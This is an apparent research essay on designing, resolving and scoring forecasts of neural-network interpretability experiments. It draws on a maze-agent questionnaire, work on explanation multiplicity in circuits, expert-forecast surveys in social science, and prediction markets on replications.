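The rule should also state what voids the question and who decides. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) is a good example. Li and Sreedhar trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later, in the same training run, went back to "he". They registered 42 predictions about when this happens and what happens inside the network; 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were void. A prediction was void if the measuring instrument failed a check set in advance, or if an edit to the training text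 damaged unrelated abilities. They voided one prediction that would have come true because the edit it concerned did such damage in two of three runs. They also counted a prediction that missed its threshold by 0.008 as a failure.

For one set of experiments, Li and Sreedhar wrote a second scoring program from the registered text, without relying on the first program's code. The two programs had to agree on invented data before anyone looked at the real results, and any later disagreement was to be settled by consulting the registered text. They did not foresee a fault in their program for counting evidence in web text, which missed all the girls' names it was meant to find because the model's vocabulary splits those names into pieces. Two predictions that relied on the counts failed, and Li and Sreedhar let the failures stand.

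*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) attached a confidence to each of 14 predictions, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 were "split". A split verdict can't receive a Brier score, so there should be a rule for treating partial success. The paper did preserve the full text of all seven versions of its design, so readers can check which rules applied when.

### What went wrong in the maze questionnaire

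Two of the questions TurnTrout asked readers were about what "we will conclude", which made the team's opinion part of the question. One was about the two sub-policies, and the other was whether further training would be "more promising" than editing for changing how often the mouse goes for the cheese. The wording was also unclear, and respondent A asked what it meant. On the sub-policies, D gave 60%, but 85% if "roughly" pursuing the cheese could mean doing so only when it was near the corner.

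The option that the network plans towards a single objective "in some reasonable sense" has a similar flaw. Almost any network that reliably reaches a target plans in some sense, and the questionnaire included no definition of "reasonable".

The patching question asked about reducing visits to the cheese while reducing visits to the corner by no more than a quarter. A and C both found the question confusing and gave no numbers. A was puzzled by a footnote that excluded "trivial" patches, such as pasting in activations from the same maze with the cheese at the top right. The footnote also makes it unclear whether the cheese vector counts, because subtracting the vector on the maze and mouse position where the team recorded it has exactly the same effect as pasting in the activations from the maze without cheese.

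For the question about redirecting the mouse, respondents had to give the probability that editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations would be enough, and the probability that it was not possible. These thresholds are nested, so if 0.01% is enough, 10% is too. Respondent A noted reading them that way. C's answers were 10, 20, 25, 35 and 15, which add up to 105, so C may have been dividing 100% among five exclusive options. If the single-activation edit counts as a success, C's Brier score is 0.49 on the nested reading and 0.31 on the exclusive one. Stating that the probabilities must not fall as the threshold rises would have prevented this ambiguity.

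The wording also seems to have changed while people were answering. B's copy of the redirection question lacks the requirement that the edit work in at least 75% of random mazes, and D mentions using "an earlier template". B and D may therefore have been forecasting a less demanding result than the others were.

The seventh respondent, who wrote separate predictions, improved on the questionnaire by including a success rate and a time limit, which was the average number of steps the mouse needs to reach cheese in the top-right corner. The respondent left only "very large" mazes undefined.

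### One question rewritten

The question about sub-policies is based on a hunch that the network has two goals. If it does, it should be possible to weaken either one without affecting the other. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Part | Rewritten question |
|---|---|
| Claim | One edit weakens the mouse's pull towards the cheese and spares its pull towards the corner; another edit does the reverse. |
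| Network and layer | The network trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five block. The team edits only the layer halfway through. |
| Inputs | The first 500 mazes of 13 by 13 squares, from an agreed random seed, that have a decision square and cheese outside the block; and the same 500 mazes without cheese. |
| Intervention | At every step, the team adds a vector to the activations. It may compute a new vector for each maze, by a recipe it publishes before the test. The recipe may use recordings of the same maze with the cheese moved or removed. |
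| Measurement | Cheese rate: how often the mouse reaches the cheese within 200 steps. Corner rate: how often it reaches the top-right square within 200 steps when there is no cheese. |
| Yes | The first edit cuts the cheese rate by at least half and the corner rate by at most a tenth. The second cuts the corner rate by at least half and the cheese rate by at most a tenth. Both cuts are relative to the unedited rates. |
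| No | Any other valid result, or no published recipes within six months. |
| Void | The unedited mouse has a cheese rate below 50% or a corner rate below 80%. |
| Adjudicator | A named person outside the team runs the published code and settles disputes from this text alone. |

An edit that only made the mouse move incoherently would lower both rates, so it could not resolve the question as yes. The edits the team published in 2023 would probably not have done so either, because subtracting the corner vector did not keep the mouse away from the corner. A question writer who finds this too strict could instead let the second edit make the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but would have to decide this before the test.

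A yes answer would not prove that the network has two goals. A network with Grietzer and Turner's single objective, which includes a fixed bonus for cheese, might pass the same test if one edit lowered the bonus and another lowered the value of the corner. Rewording the question can't fix this problem.

### Several circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of what a network does can meet the field's usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer 1 if either is true.

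The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. For each one, they listed the consistent ways of reading its neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or". Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match with a form of patching, in which they changed an intermediate step to the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same answer. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

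Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the second.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network's behaviour on it rules out few explanations. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four tasks. The evidence so far suggests that real tasks may not constrain the explanation much more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of candidate circuits grows so fast with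 the size of the network that some quite different ones produce almost the same output. The small difference doesn't change the network's answer if the network prefers that answer by a clear margin.

Yavuz found something similar with questions that need an intermediate step. For example, the answer to one riddle about *The Lion King* is Scar, but solving it first requires identifying the hero, Simba. Patching twelve neurons with activations from a plain question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models and a range of questions, such patches switched the preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone. This was more common when the model's confidence had been low (13 of 15) than when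 it had been high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

"Will the team find that the network uses algorithm X?" is therefore an unsafe question. The answer could be yes for X and also for its rival, so it would depend on which one the team looked for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams that published incompatible accounts of the same algorithmic task.

### Settling the effect and leaving the circuit open

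Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the effect of an intervention, which has a definite answer even if more than one circuit could explain the behavior. For example, "Which neurons carry information about Simba?" may have several answers, but "Can patching four or fewer of these twelve neurons make Qwen3-1.7B prefer Simba to Scar?" has only one, which is yes. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar, pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network.

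This has a drawback, since someone can predict an effect correctly for the wrong reason. The best remedy is to choose an intervention for which the rival explanations imply different results. Suppose a network carries a signal along two wires, and its output is 1 if either wire is on. One researcher attributes the behaviour to the first wire and another to the second, and each wire alone does reproduce it. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. But if both researchers predict what happens when only the first wire is cut, the one who credited that wire will be wrong. Cutting each wire in turn, and then both, shows that each wire is a backup for the other.

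*Dead Salmons* recommends targeted interventions of this kind, but acknowledges that two incompatible explanations can both score perfectly. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, the competing circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so a test can at least sometimes distinguish between rival explanations. A question about rival algorithms should therefore include "both pass" and "neither passes" among the possible answers.

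### Checking the measuring tool

A forecast can also fail because the tool used to settle it is faulty. Researchers can test a tool on networks whose circuits they already know, such as those made by converting a short program into weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite 2024 work by Gupta and colleagues, and by Thurnherr and Scheurer, that evaluates interpretability methods on synthetic tasks. A resolution rule could require the tool to recover the built-in circuit in, say, nine of ten such networks, and void the question if it doesn't. Because researchers know the built-in circuit, they can notice when the tool returns a different circuit that gives the same answers. A tool that passes could still fail on a trained network, which may be much less tidy.

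The opposite check uses a network that has learned nothing. *Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. *Dead Salmons* applied a simple probe to the activations of a language model with random weights, and the probe still did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

This matters for the maze question about whether a probe could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. The cheese is visible in the picture, and an untrained network might pass on enough of it for a probe to find the cheese. We would then learn little from a yes about what training had produced. A better question is whether the probe does better on the trained network than on each of 20 copies with random weights. If training made no difference, the trained network would rank first among the 21 networks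 less than 5% of the time.

### Conditional forecasts

A commenter on the maze questionnaire welcomed the predictions but asked whether the team had also written down what they expected if a particular assumption held and if it didn't. Otherwise, the commenter pointed out, someone whose prediction fails can explain the error away and keep their favorite assumptions.

Suppose a theorist is 60% confident that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the mouse, however long the walk. The test is whether straight-line distance to the cheese improves predictions of the mouse's choice by at least two percentage points, once the number of steps is known. The theorist gives this an 80% chance if the belief is true and 20% if it is false, so the overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. If the test fails, the theorist's confidence should fall to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%. If the conditional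 forecasts were 60% and 50% instead, the same failure would lower it only to 55%, and the theorist could tell in advance that the experiment was a poor test of the theory. In the maze team's second analysis the improvement was 0.7 points, so a theorist with the first set of forecasts would have had to drop from 60% to about 27%.

Only the 56% can receive a Brier score, because nobody directly observes whether the belief is true. The conditional forecasts can be scored only if their condition is something a person can check, for example "if the probe beats all 20 random networks, there is an 85% chance that the edit works". The question is void if the condition fails, so a forecaster who relies on conditional questions needs to start with more of them.

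## Whom to ask: what surveys of experts about experiments show

Social scientists have much better data on whose forecasts deserve trust than the maze questionnaire provides. Over the past decade they have asked thousands of people to predict the results of experiments on human behaviour, and compared professors with students, specialists with outsiders, and individuals with groups.

### A typing task and 208 experts

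*Predicting Experimental Results* (2017, journal version 2018), by the economists DellaVigna and Pope, is the most detailed comparison. They paid 9,861 online workers $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. The instructions differed in only one paragraph, which had 18 versions. In one version, the score did not affect pay. Others offered a bonus per point, a bonus paid weeks later, a lottery ticket or a donation to the Red Cross, and one just included a request to try hard. About 550 workers saw each version.

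DellaVigna and Pope then invited 314 economists and psychologists to forecast the average scores, and 208 gave complete answers. The experts saw the results of three versions (1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with a bonus of 10 cents) and predicted the other 15. To prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts. The table shows some of the versions.

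| What the workers were offered | Experts' average forecast | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,057 | 2,132 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,657 | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points for the Red Cross | 1,894 | 1,907 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid two weeks later | 1,933 | 2,004 |
| 40 cents whatever the score | 1,709 | 1,602 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,007 | 2,188 |
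| "Please try as hard as you can" | 1,757 | 1,740 |

The main measure of accuracy was the absolute error, the gap between forecast and result, averaged over the 15 versions. The experts' average forecast missed by 93 points, or about 5% of a typical score. It missed by more than 200 points only once, for the version with a bonus of a cent per 1,000 points.

Individual experts did much worse than the average forecast, missing by 169 points on average. The average forecast beat 96% of them. On any single version, though, 37% of the experts came closer than the average forecast. These were mostly different people each time, so nobody could have picked them out in advance.

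### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

A forecaster's error has one part that the whole group shares and another that is specific to that forecaster. Suppose three experts forecast 1,457, 1,657 and 1,857 points for the tiny bonus, where the true score was 1,883. Their forecasts are too low by 426, 226 and 26 points, and the average squared error is 77,743. The mean forecast, 1,657, has a squared error of 226² = 51,076. The difference, 26,667, equals the average squared distance of the three forecasts from their mean.

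This holds for any set of forecasts:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the average forecast + scatter of the individuals around it

Averaging the predictions of a whole group removes their scatter but not their shared bias. If only a few people are drawn at random from a large group, some scatter remains in the average, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of people drawn.

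DellaVigna and Pope's results fit this closely. The squared error was 49,822 for the typical expert and 12,606 for the average of all 208, so the scatter was 37,216. A group of five should have a fifth of the scatter, for a squared error of 20,049, and a group of twenty should have a twentieth, for 14,467. When they repeatedly drew groups of these sizes from their experts, they got 20,081 and 14,430. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first five or so people.

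The same formula applies to probabilities and the Brier score. The six maze forecasters gave an average probability of 19% to the claim that editing 0.01% of the activations would redirect the mouse. If the single-activation edit counts as a success, their individual Brier scores average 0.67, and the pooled forecast scores 0.65. Pooling hardly helps because all six were too pessimistic, so they shared nearly all of the error.

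### Rank, citations and field

DellaVigna and Pope tested several ways of choosing better experts, which might have made averaging unnecessary, but none of them worked. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for citations and field. The least-cited third of the experts was the most accurate. Psychologists, behavioural economists and other economists did about equally well. Experts who had used the same online workforce in their own research did about as well as those who had not.

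In the most direct test, experts did 7 points worse on versions related to their own papers, which could easily be chance. The data rule out an improvement of more than 9 points.

DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from four groups of non-experts. The rank correlation in the table measures how well a forecaster ordered the 15 versions. It is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one.

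| Group | Error, typical individual | Error, group average | Rank correlation, typical individual | Rank correlation, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students in economics | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

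The online workers were the worst at predicting scores, yet their average forecast put the versions in almost exactly the right order. Their error was in the overall level of the scores, which a quarter of them underestimated by at least 200 points. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that the answer form caused this, because forecasters had to move a slider that started too far to the left.

A short test identified good forecasters better than a CV did. One of the 15 versions paid 4 cents per 100 points, and anyone could estimate the result from the scores for 1 and 10 cents. People who did well on this question also tended to do well on the others, especially among the online workers. DellaVigna and Pope used it, along with measures such as confidence and time spent, to select the most promising fifth of the online workers. Averages of 20 people from this fifth missed by 81 points, compared with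 101 for 20 academic experts. (They made the selection with a formula fitted to other forecasters' data, so the result isn't just a matter of picking winners afterwards.)

Online workers who had done the typing task before forecasting were 24 points less accurate than those who had not. Paying online workers more for accuracy made no difference.

The experts foresaw little of this. They expected the most-cited researchers to be more accurate than the rest and PhD students to be less accurate, but neither was true.

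### Comparing experts with a simple rule

The experts' rough accuracy is less impressive if a crude rule does as well. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, tested this by drawing straight lines between the three results the experts had seen and using them to predict the other scores. The rule assumes that people care only about expected pay per point, so delays, lotteries and appeals make no difference. Its squared error was 49,865, practically the same as the typical economist's. A variant that assumes people work as hard for the Red Cross as for themselves reduced the error to 34,639.

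Bowen concludes that the economists did no better than the rule because they overestimated psychological effects. For example, the two-week delay lowered the score by 25 points, from 2,029 to 2,004, while the experts' average forecast implied a fall of 96. But Bowen compares the rule with individual experts. The group's average forecast, at 12,606, was far better than either version of the rule, so the experts collectively knew something that the straight lines leave out.

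In a follow-up, *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), a simple rule beat expert forecasts more clearly. DellaVigna and Pope repeated the experiment unchanged and also tested whether the results differed by demographic group, country and culture, task, measure of output, and the presence of a consent form. Experts forecast how well the results would hold up. Overall, assuming that nothing would change was an excellent guide, while the experts' forecasts were not very informative. The exact repetition matched the original almost perfectly, and the results were just as stable across demographic groups, which was more stability than the experts had expected. Changing the task altered the results more, mainly because the new task gave noisier data.

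### When experts miss together

The experts' shared bias was small in the typing study but has been large elsewhere. Several of the clearest cases are megastudies, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as very large field experiments that test many treatments at once on the same outcome.

In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a megastudy on exercise. For four weeks, 61,293 members of an American gym chain received one of 53 programmes of messages and small rewards, or nothing. The members who received nothing went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Collins (2022) notes in *Megastudy scepticism* that the best programme added 0.40 visits a week. The average programme added about one visit every six weeks.

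All groups of forecasters expected far more. By Bowen's account, 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted 2.5 extra visits a week, about fifteen times the measured gain. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes a lower figure for the forecasters as a whole, "9.1 times too optimistic". The figures may differ because the forecasts were for total visits, including the usual 1.48 a week. Collins lists average forecasts for nine of the programmes, which come to about 3.2 visits. Subtracting 1.48 leaves a gain of about 1.8, ten times the measured one. The practitioners' 2.5 would likewise mean about one extra visit, still about six times the measured gain. Either way, predicting that no programme would have any effect would have been much more accurate.

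The forecasters also seemed unable to tell which programmes would work best, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each person judged only three of the 53 programmes, so each programme received about five forecasts from practitioners, nine from academics and 17 from laypeople. As Collins points out, few forecasters could compare similar programmes. They expected a programme offering 725 loyalty points, worth 52 cents, to work better than one offering 300 points, worth $1.08. Most of the measured differences between programmes were also too small to distinguish from noise.

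A later megastudy avoided some of these problems. It tested 22 text messages reminding nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccination, and the forecasters judged all 22. The messages raised the vaccination rate by 2.1 percentage points on average. Laypeople got the average about right, and their forecasts for the individual messages correlated with the results at 0.6. The forecasts of the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results. Neither group picked the most effective message, which told customers that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

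Accounts differ on whether the scientists expected too much or too little. Collins writes that they underestimated the gain by about a quarter. Bowen, who analysed forecasts from 24 professors and graduate students, reports an average forecast of 4.5 points, more than double the real gain. A few extreme forecasts could explain the difference. The squared error in Bowen's analysis is 64, and the average overestimate of 2.4 points accounts for only about 6 of that, so the forecasts varied widely. If a few were extreme, the median would have been a better summary than the mean, which a single extreme forecast can shift a long way.

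In the third case, experts and laypeople made the same mistake. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight kinds of text message on 3.66 million customers of another pharmacy chain. One offered a free return trip to the pharmacy for a COVID-19 booster. Both laypeople and behavioural scientists with PhDs expected this offer to work best, but it raised the vaccination rate by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for a reminder without the ride. Earlier studies had given reason to doubt the offer, because they found that cash rewards did not increase vaccination, and people can spend cash on a taxi. Asking a more varied group would not have helped here, because the free ride appealed to laypeople and experts alike.

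Laboratory biologists have made a similar mistake. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about the first six mouse experiments in a project to repeat prominent cancer studies. On average, the researchers gave a 75% probability that each new experiment would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and a 50% probability that the effect would be at least as large. Results were available for five of the six experiments, and all five had failed on both criteria.

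The Brier score for the first question was 0.55, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score for the second was 0.26, which is better but doesn't show much insight. Even if the original estimates were unbiased, a repetition should produce a larger effect only about half the time, so someone who fully trusted the originals would answer about 50%.

Specialist knowledge seemed to make forecasts less accurate. Benjamin and colleagues found many of their experts through papers that cited or resembled one of the original studies. These experts did worse on the studies closest to their own work, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.52 on the others, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, did somewhat better.

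These comparisons need caution because none of the five repetitions succeeded. The most pessimistic forecaster therefore automatically scores best, and nobody can tell whether the highly cited researchers knew which studies were weak or distrusted all of them equally. Critics also questioned whether the repetitions were faithful to the original experiments, and two were arguably uninterpretable. The five were an early part of a larger project, which had repeated 50 experiments by the time of its final report, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021).

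### A hundred projects

A single experiment, or five, may be unusual. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) has the broadest data so far, from a website where researchers post planned studies and anyone can predict the results. It covers all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, so the optimism about gyms was an extreme case of a common pattern. But the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the study's field made no difference. People who were good at forecasting one study tended to be good at forecasting others, which supports using track records. A panel of motivated regular forecasters did better than average,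 but other repeat forecasters did not, so practice alone seems insufficient.

Confident forecasters were less accurate, as among the cancer researchers. In the typing study, confident students and online workers were more accurate, while confidence hardly mattered among experts. Given these mixed results, giving confident people extra weight would be unwise. Language models may be another source of forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), they did much better than a rule that predicts no effect.

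### Choosing forecasters for a study of mechanisms

The arithmetic of averaging also applies to forecasts about neural networks. Averaging five forecasters removes 80% of the scatter and averaging twenty removes 95%, so a researcher who already has twenty would do better to write more questions than to recruit more forecasters. These figures hold only if the forecasters are drawn at random from the field. Five people from one laboratory, who have read and argued about the same papers, will share more of their errors, and their average will look more reliable than it is.

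The finding that specialists have no advantage is less likely to carry over to neural networks. An undergraduate starts with much of the relevant knowledge about working for money or putting off a trip to the gym, because everybody has some experience of such things, but nobody has everyday experience of activations. A layperson asked whether a probe on the middle layer will find the cheese would probably have to guess what the question means. DellaVigna and Pope thought that experts might have an advantage in settings with more technical or institutional detail.

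The closest equivalent to the economics PhD students would be machine-learning researchers who understand the question but don't work on interpretability. A sensible design would recruit perhaps ten of them and ten specialists and report the two groups separately, since nobody yet knows which is better. Outsiders may also be easier to recruit. DellaVigna and Pope got complete or nearly complete answers from 68% of the experts they invited, but they wrote personal emails and invited only people at least one of them had a connection to. Benjamin and colleagues got 6%. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), researchers invited 71 people who had published on the game they were studying, and six took part.

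Forecasters should see some results first. To predict how far accuracy falls when a researcher ablates a particular part of a network, they need to know how far it falls after ablating random parts of the same size, just as the economists needed to know what people score without a bonus. The gym study suggests also showing forecasters all the planned interventions together so they can compare them. But examples also make the task easier, so a simple rule based on them should be scored alongside the forecasters. For an ablation, the rule might be that the chosen part matters no more than a random one. For predicting whether a finding will hold in a second network, the obvious rule is that nothing changes. This rule did well for the typing task, but it may do badly for circuits, which can change when researchers merely swap the example inputs.

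One question should be a warm-up that a careful person can answer from the examples, like the 4-cent bonus. It takes a minute and gives some indication of who has understood the task. The answer form should start blank, with no slider in a default position.

Offering prizes only to the best forecasters can distort their answers. Benjamin and colleagues gave the largest prizes to the top two, and with only a handful of questions, forecasters could improve their chances of finishing first by giving extreme probabilities. DellaVigna and Pope avoided this by picking five forecasters at random and paying each according to their squared error, so forecasters could expect to earn the most by giving their honest best guess.

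The proponents of a theory should be allowed to forecast, because their predictions show what the theory implies, and a failed prediction then counts against it. But their forecasts should not go into the pooled forecast. The scientists who designed the flu messages could not tell which would work, and the cancer researchers were most optimistic about studies close to their own. These are only two cases, and in the maze case Turner erred in the other direction, giving his own methods too little credit. Scoring proponents separately would show which pattern is more common. Anyone who has seen even preliminary results should not forecast at all.

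It is hard to say whether forecasters will be too optimistic about mechanisms. Most social experiments measure the size of an effect, and the people who design a treatment hope that the effect is large. Edits to a network are similar, since their effects also have a size and a natural zero. But the six maze forecasters were, if anything, too pessimistic about the edit that redirected the mouse. Correcting forecasts about networks for optimism would be premature, because nobody has measured that optimism in forecasts about networks.

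Questions about which structure a network contains differ more from the social experiments. If half of a group expects an edit to lower accuracy by 10 points and the other half expects 30, the average of 20 is a possible result and may well be close. If instead half of the group gives 95% to a single objective and 5% to several goals, and the other half gives the reverse, the pooled forecast is 50% for each. Its Brier score is 0.25, better than the forecasters' average score of 0.45, but a researcher learns from it only that people disagree, even though half of them are nearly right. For such questions, the individual credences should be published along with the average. The form should also let forecasters add a structure that isn't listed, because averaging can't produce an answer that none of them considered.

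## Survey or prediction market: the evidence from replications

A survey average gives a guess the same weight as an answer from someone who has studied the experiment closely. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and those who think they know more can bet more. To test whether this improves forecasts, researchers have opened markets on replications, which are repeat runs of published experiments.

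### How a replication market works

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated experiments from three leading journals. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) ran two-week markets on 44 of these replications, 23 in November 2012 and 21 in October 2014. With one exception, a contract paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and nothing otherwise. Each participant received $100 to trade with.

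If a contract costs 70 cents, traders who think the chance of success is above 70% expect to profit by buying it, and those who think it is lower expect to profit by selling. The price can therefore serve as the group's estimate of the probability. This works best when traders start with equal sums and make fairly small bets.

In a small market, a buyer might wait days for a seller. Dreber and colleagues therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. It set prices by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought s more contracts than they have sold, the price is

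price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

The organisers choose b, the liquidity parameter. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price. Because the price rises during a purchase, the cost of a trade is the increase in

C(s) = b × ln(1 + e^(s/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50%. A trader who wants to raise it to 80% must buy until e^(s/100) equals 4, which takes 138.6 contracts. The cost is 100 × ln 5 − 100 × ln 2, or $91.6. If the replication succeeds, the contracts pay $138.6, for a profit of $47.0. If it fails, the trader loses the $91.6.

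The profit or loss always equals b times the logarithm of the actual outcome's new probability divided by its old probability. Here that is 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 for a success and 100 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6 for a failure. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honesty. A trader who believes the chance is 80% has an expected profit of $19.3 from moving the price to 80%, but $14.8 from moving it to 90%.

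The rule also limits how much the organisers can lose. When one trader moves the price up and another moves it back, their gains and losses cancel, so the organisers' loss depends only on the first and last prices and the outcome. If the price starts at 50%, they can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, per question, however many people trade.

Dreber and colleagues set b to 100, so the trade to 80% would have used up nearly all of a participant's money. This kept any one person from dominating. Forty-seven people traded in the first round and 45 in the second. Markets averaged 27 traders and 57 transactions each.

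### Four projects and 103 findings

Replicators completed 41 of the 44 experiments, and 16 succeeded. The final market price was on the correct side of 50% for 29 of the 41, or 71%. In a survey before trading began, the participants' average probability estimate was on the correct side for 23 of 40, or 58%. Weighting the estimates by self-rated expertise reduced this to 20 of 40, no better than chance.

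Three similar projects followed. Camerer and colleagues (2016) ran markets on 18 economics experiments, and Camerer and colleagues (2018) on 21 social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Forsell and colleagues (2019) covered 24 findings from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated each experiment. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined all four datasets, which contained 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers, in *Predicting replicability*. They counted a price or survey average of at least 50% as a prediction of success.

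| Field and forecasting study | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
| Economics (Camerer and colleagues, 2016) | 18 | 61% | 75% | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Many Labs 2 (Forsell and colleagues) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| *Science* and *Nature* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
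| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

The economics result is weaker than it looks, because 11 of the 18 experiments replicated, and someone who predicted success every time would also have been correct on 11.

Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, while 25 of the 72 priced higher failed to replicate. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of these 25 may be real effects that the replications were too small to detect.

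All 103 findings come from psychology, economics and other social sciences. The US programme SCORE and the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated biomedical experiments, have also collected forecasts, so researchers could check the pattern on other findings. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since the cancer researchers whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed were far too optimistic.

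### Prices that were too high

Dreber and colleagues checked calibration by fitting a straight line that predicts the outcome from the price. Perfectly calibrated prices would give a line that starts at 0 and has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.995, but the line started at −0.167, which means that findings priced at 60% replicated only about 43% of the time. With 41 replications, this gap could have been chance, and they concluded that the prices were good estimates of the probability of replication. Across the 103 findings in the pooled data, however, the average price was 63% and the replication rate was 49%, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

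The excess was between 14 and 19 percentage points in three of the projects, but under 2 points for the *Science* and *Nature* experiments. The size of the replications may explain the difference. Replications in the psychology and economics projects had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, so many real effects would have been smaller and easier to miss. The *Science* and *Nature* project recruited enough people, in two stages, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Forecasters in the earlier projects may therefore have judged the findings fairly well but overestimated the replications' ability to detect real effects. In Many Labs 2, the replication rate fell short of the market prices despite very large samples, but the project also applied a much stricter significance threshold.

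A contract pays according to the result of a replication, which can differ from whether the hypothesis is true. Dreber and colleagues tried to convert market prices into probabilities that the hypotheses were true. A replication can succeed because the test detects a true effect or because it gives a false alarm. If the test detects 90% of true effects and gives false alarms 5% of the time, a price of 55% implies that the hypothesis has a probability of (0.55 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 59%. Using figures for each study, they estimated that the median hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the original experiment and 56% after it. A successful replication raised the median to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%.

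In a comment with the same title as the paper it discusses, *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Gelman (2015) objected to calling such hypotheses "true" or "false". He thinks a hypothesis's "probability of being true" generally has no real meaning. For instance, an effect may exist but be tiny, or appear in one group of people and not in another. This is a good objection to the 9% and the 56%, but it doesn't apply to the prices, because they refer to a specified test. Markets on mechanisms would need a specified test for the same reason.

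### Markets against surveys

The markets got 75 findings right and the surveys got 68. Gordon and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. Their counts imply that the two methods disagreed about only 11 findings, and the markets were right about nine of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

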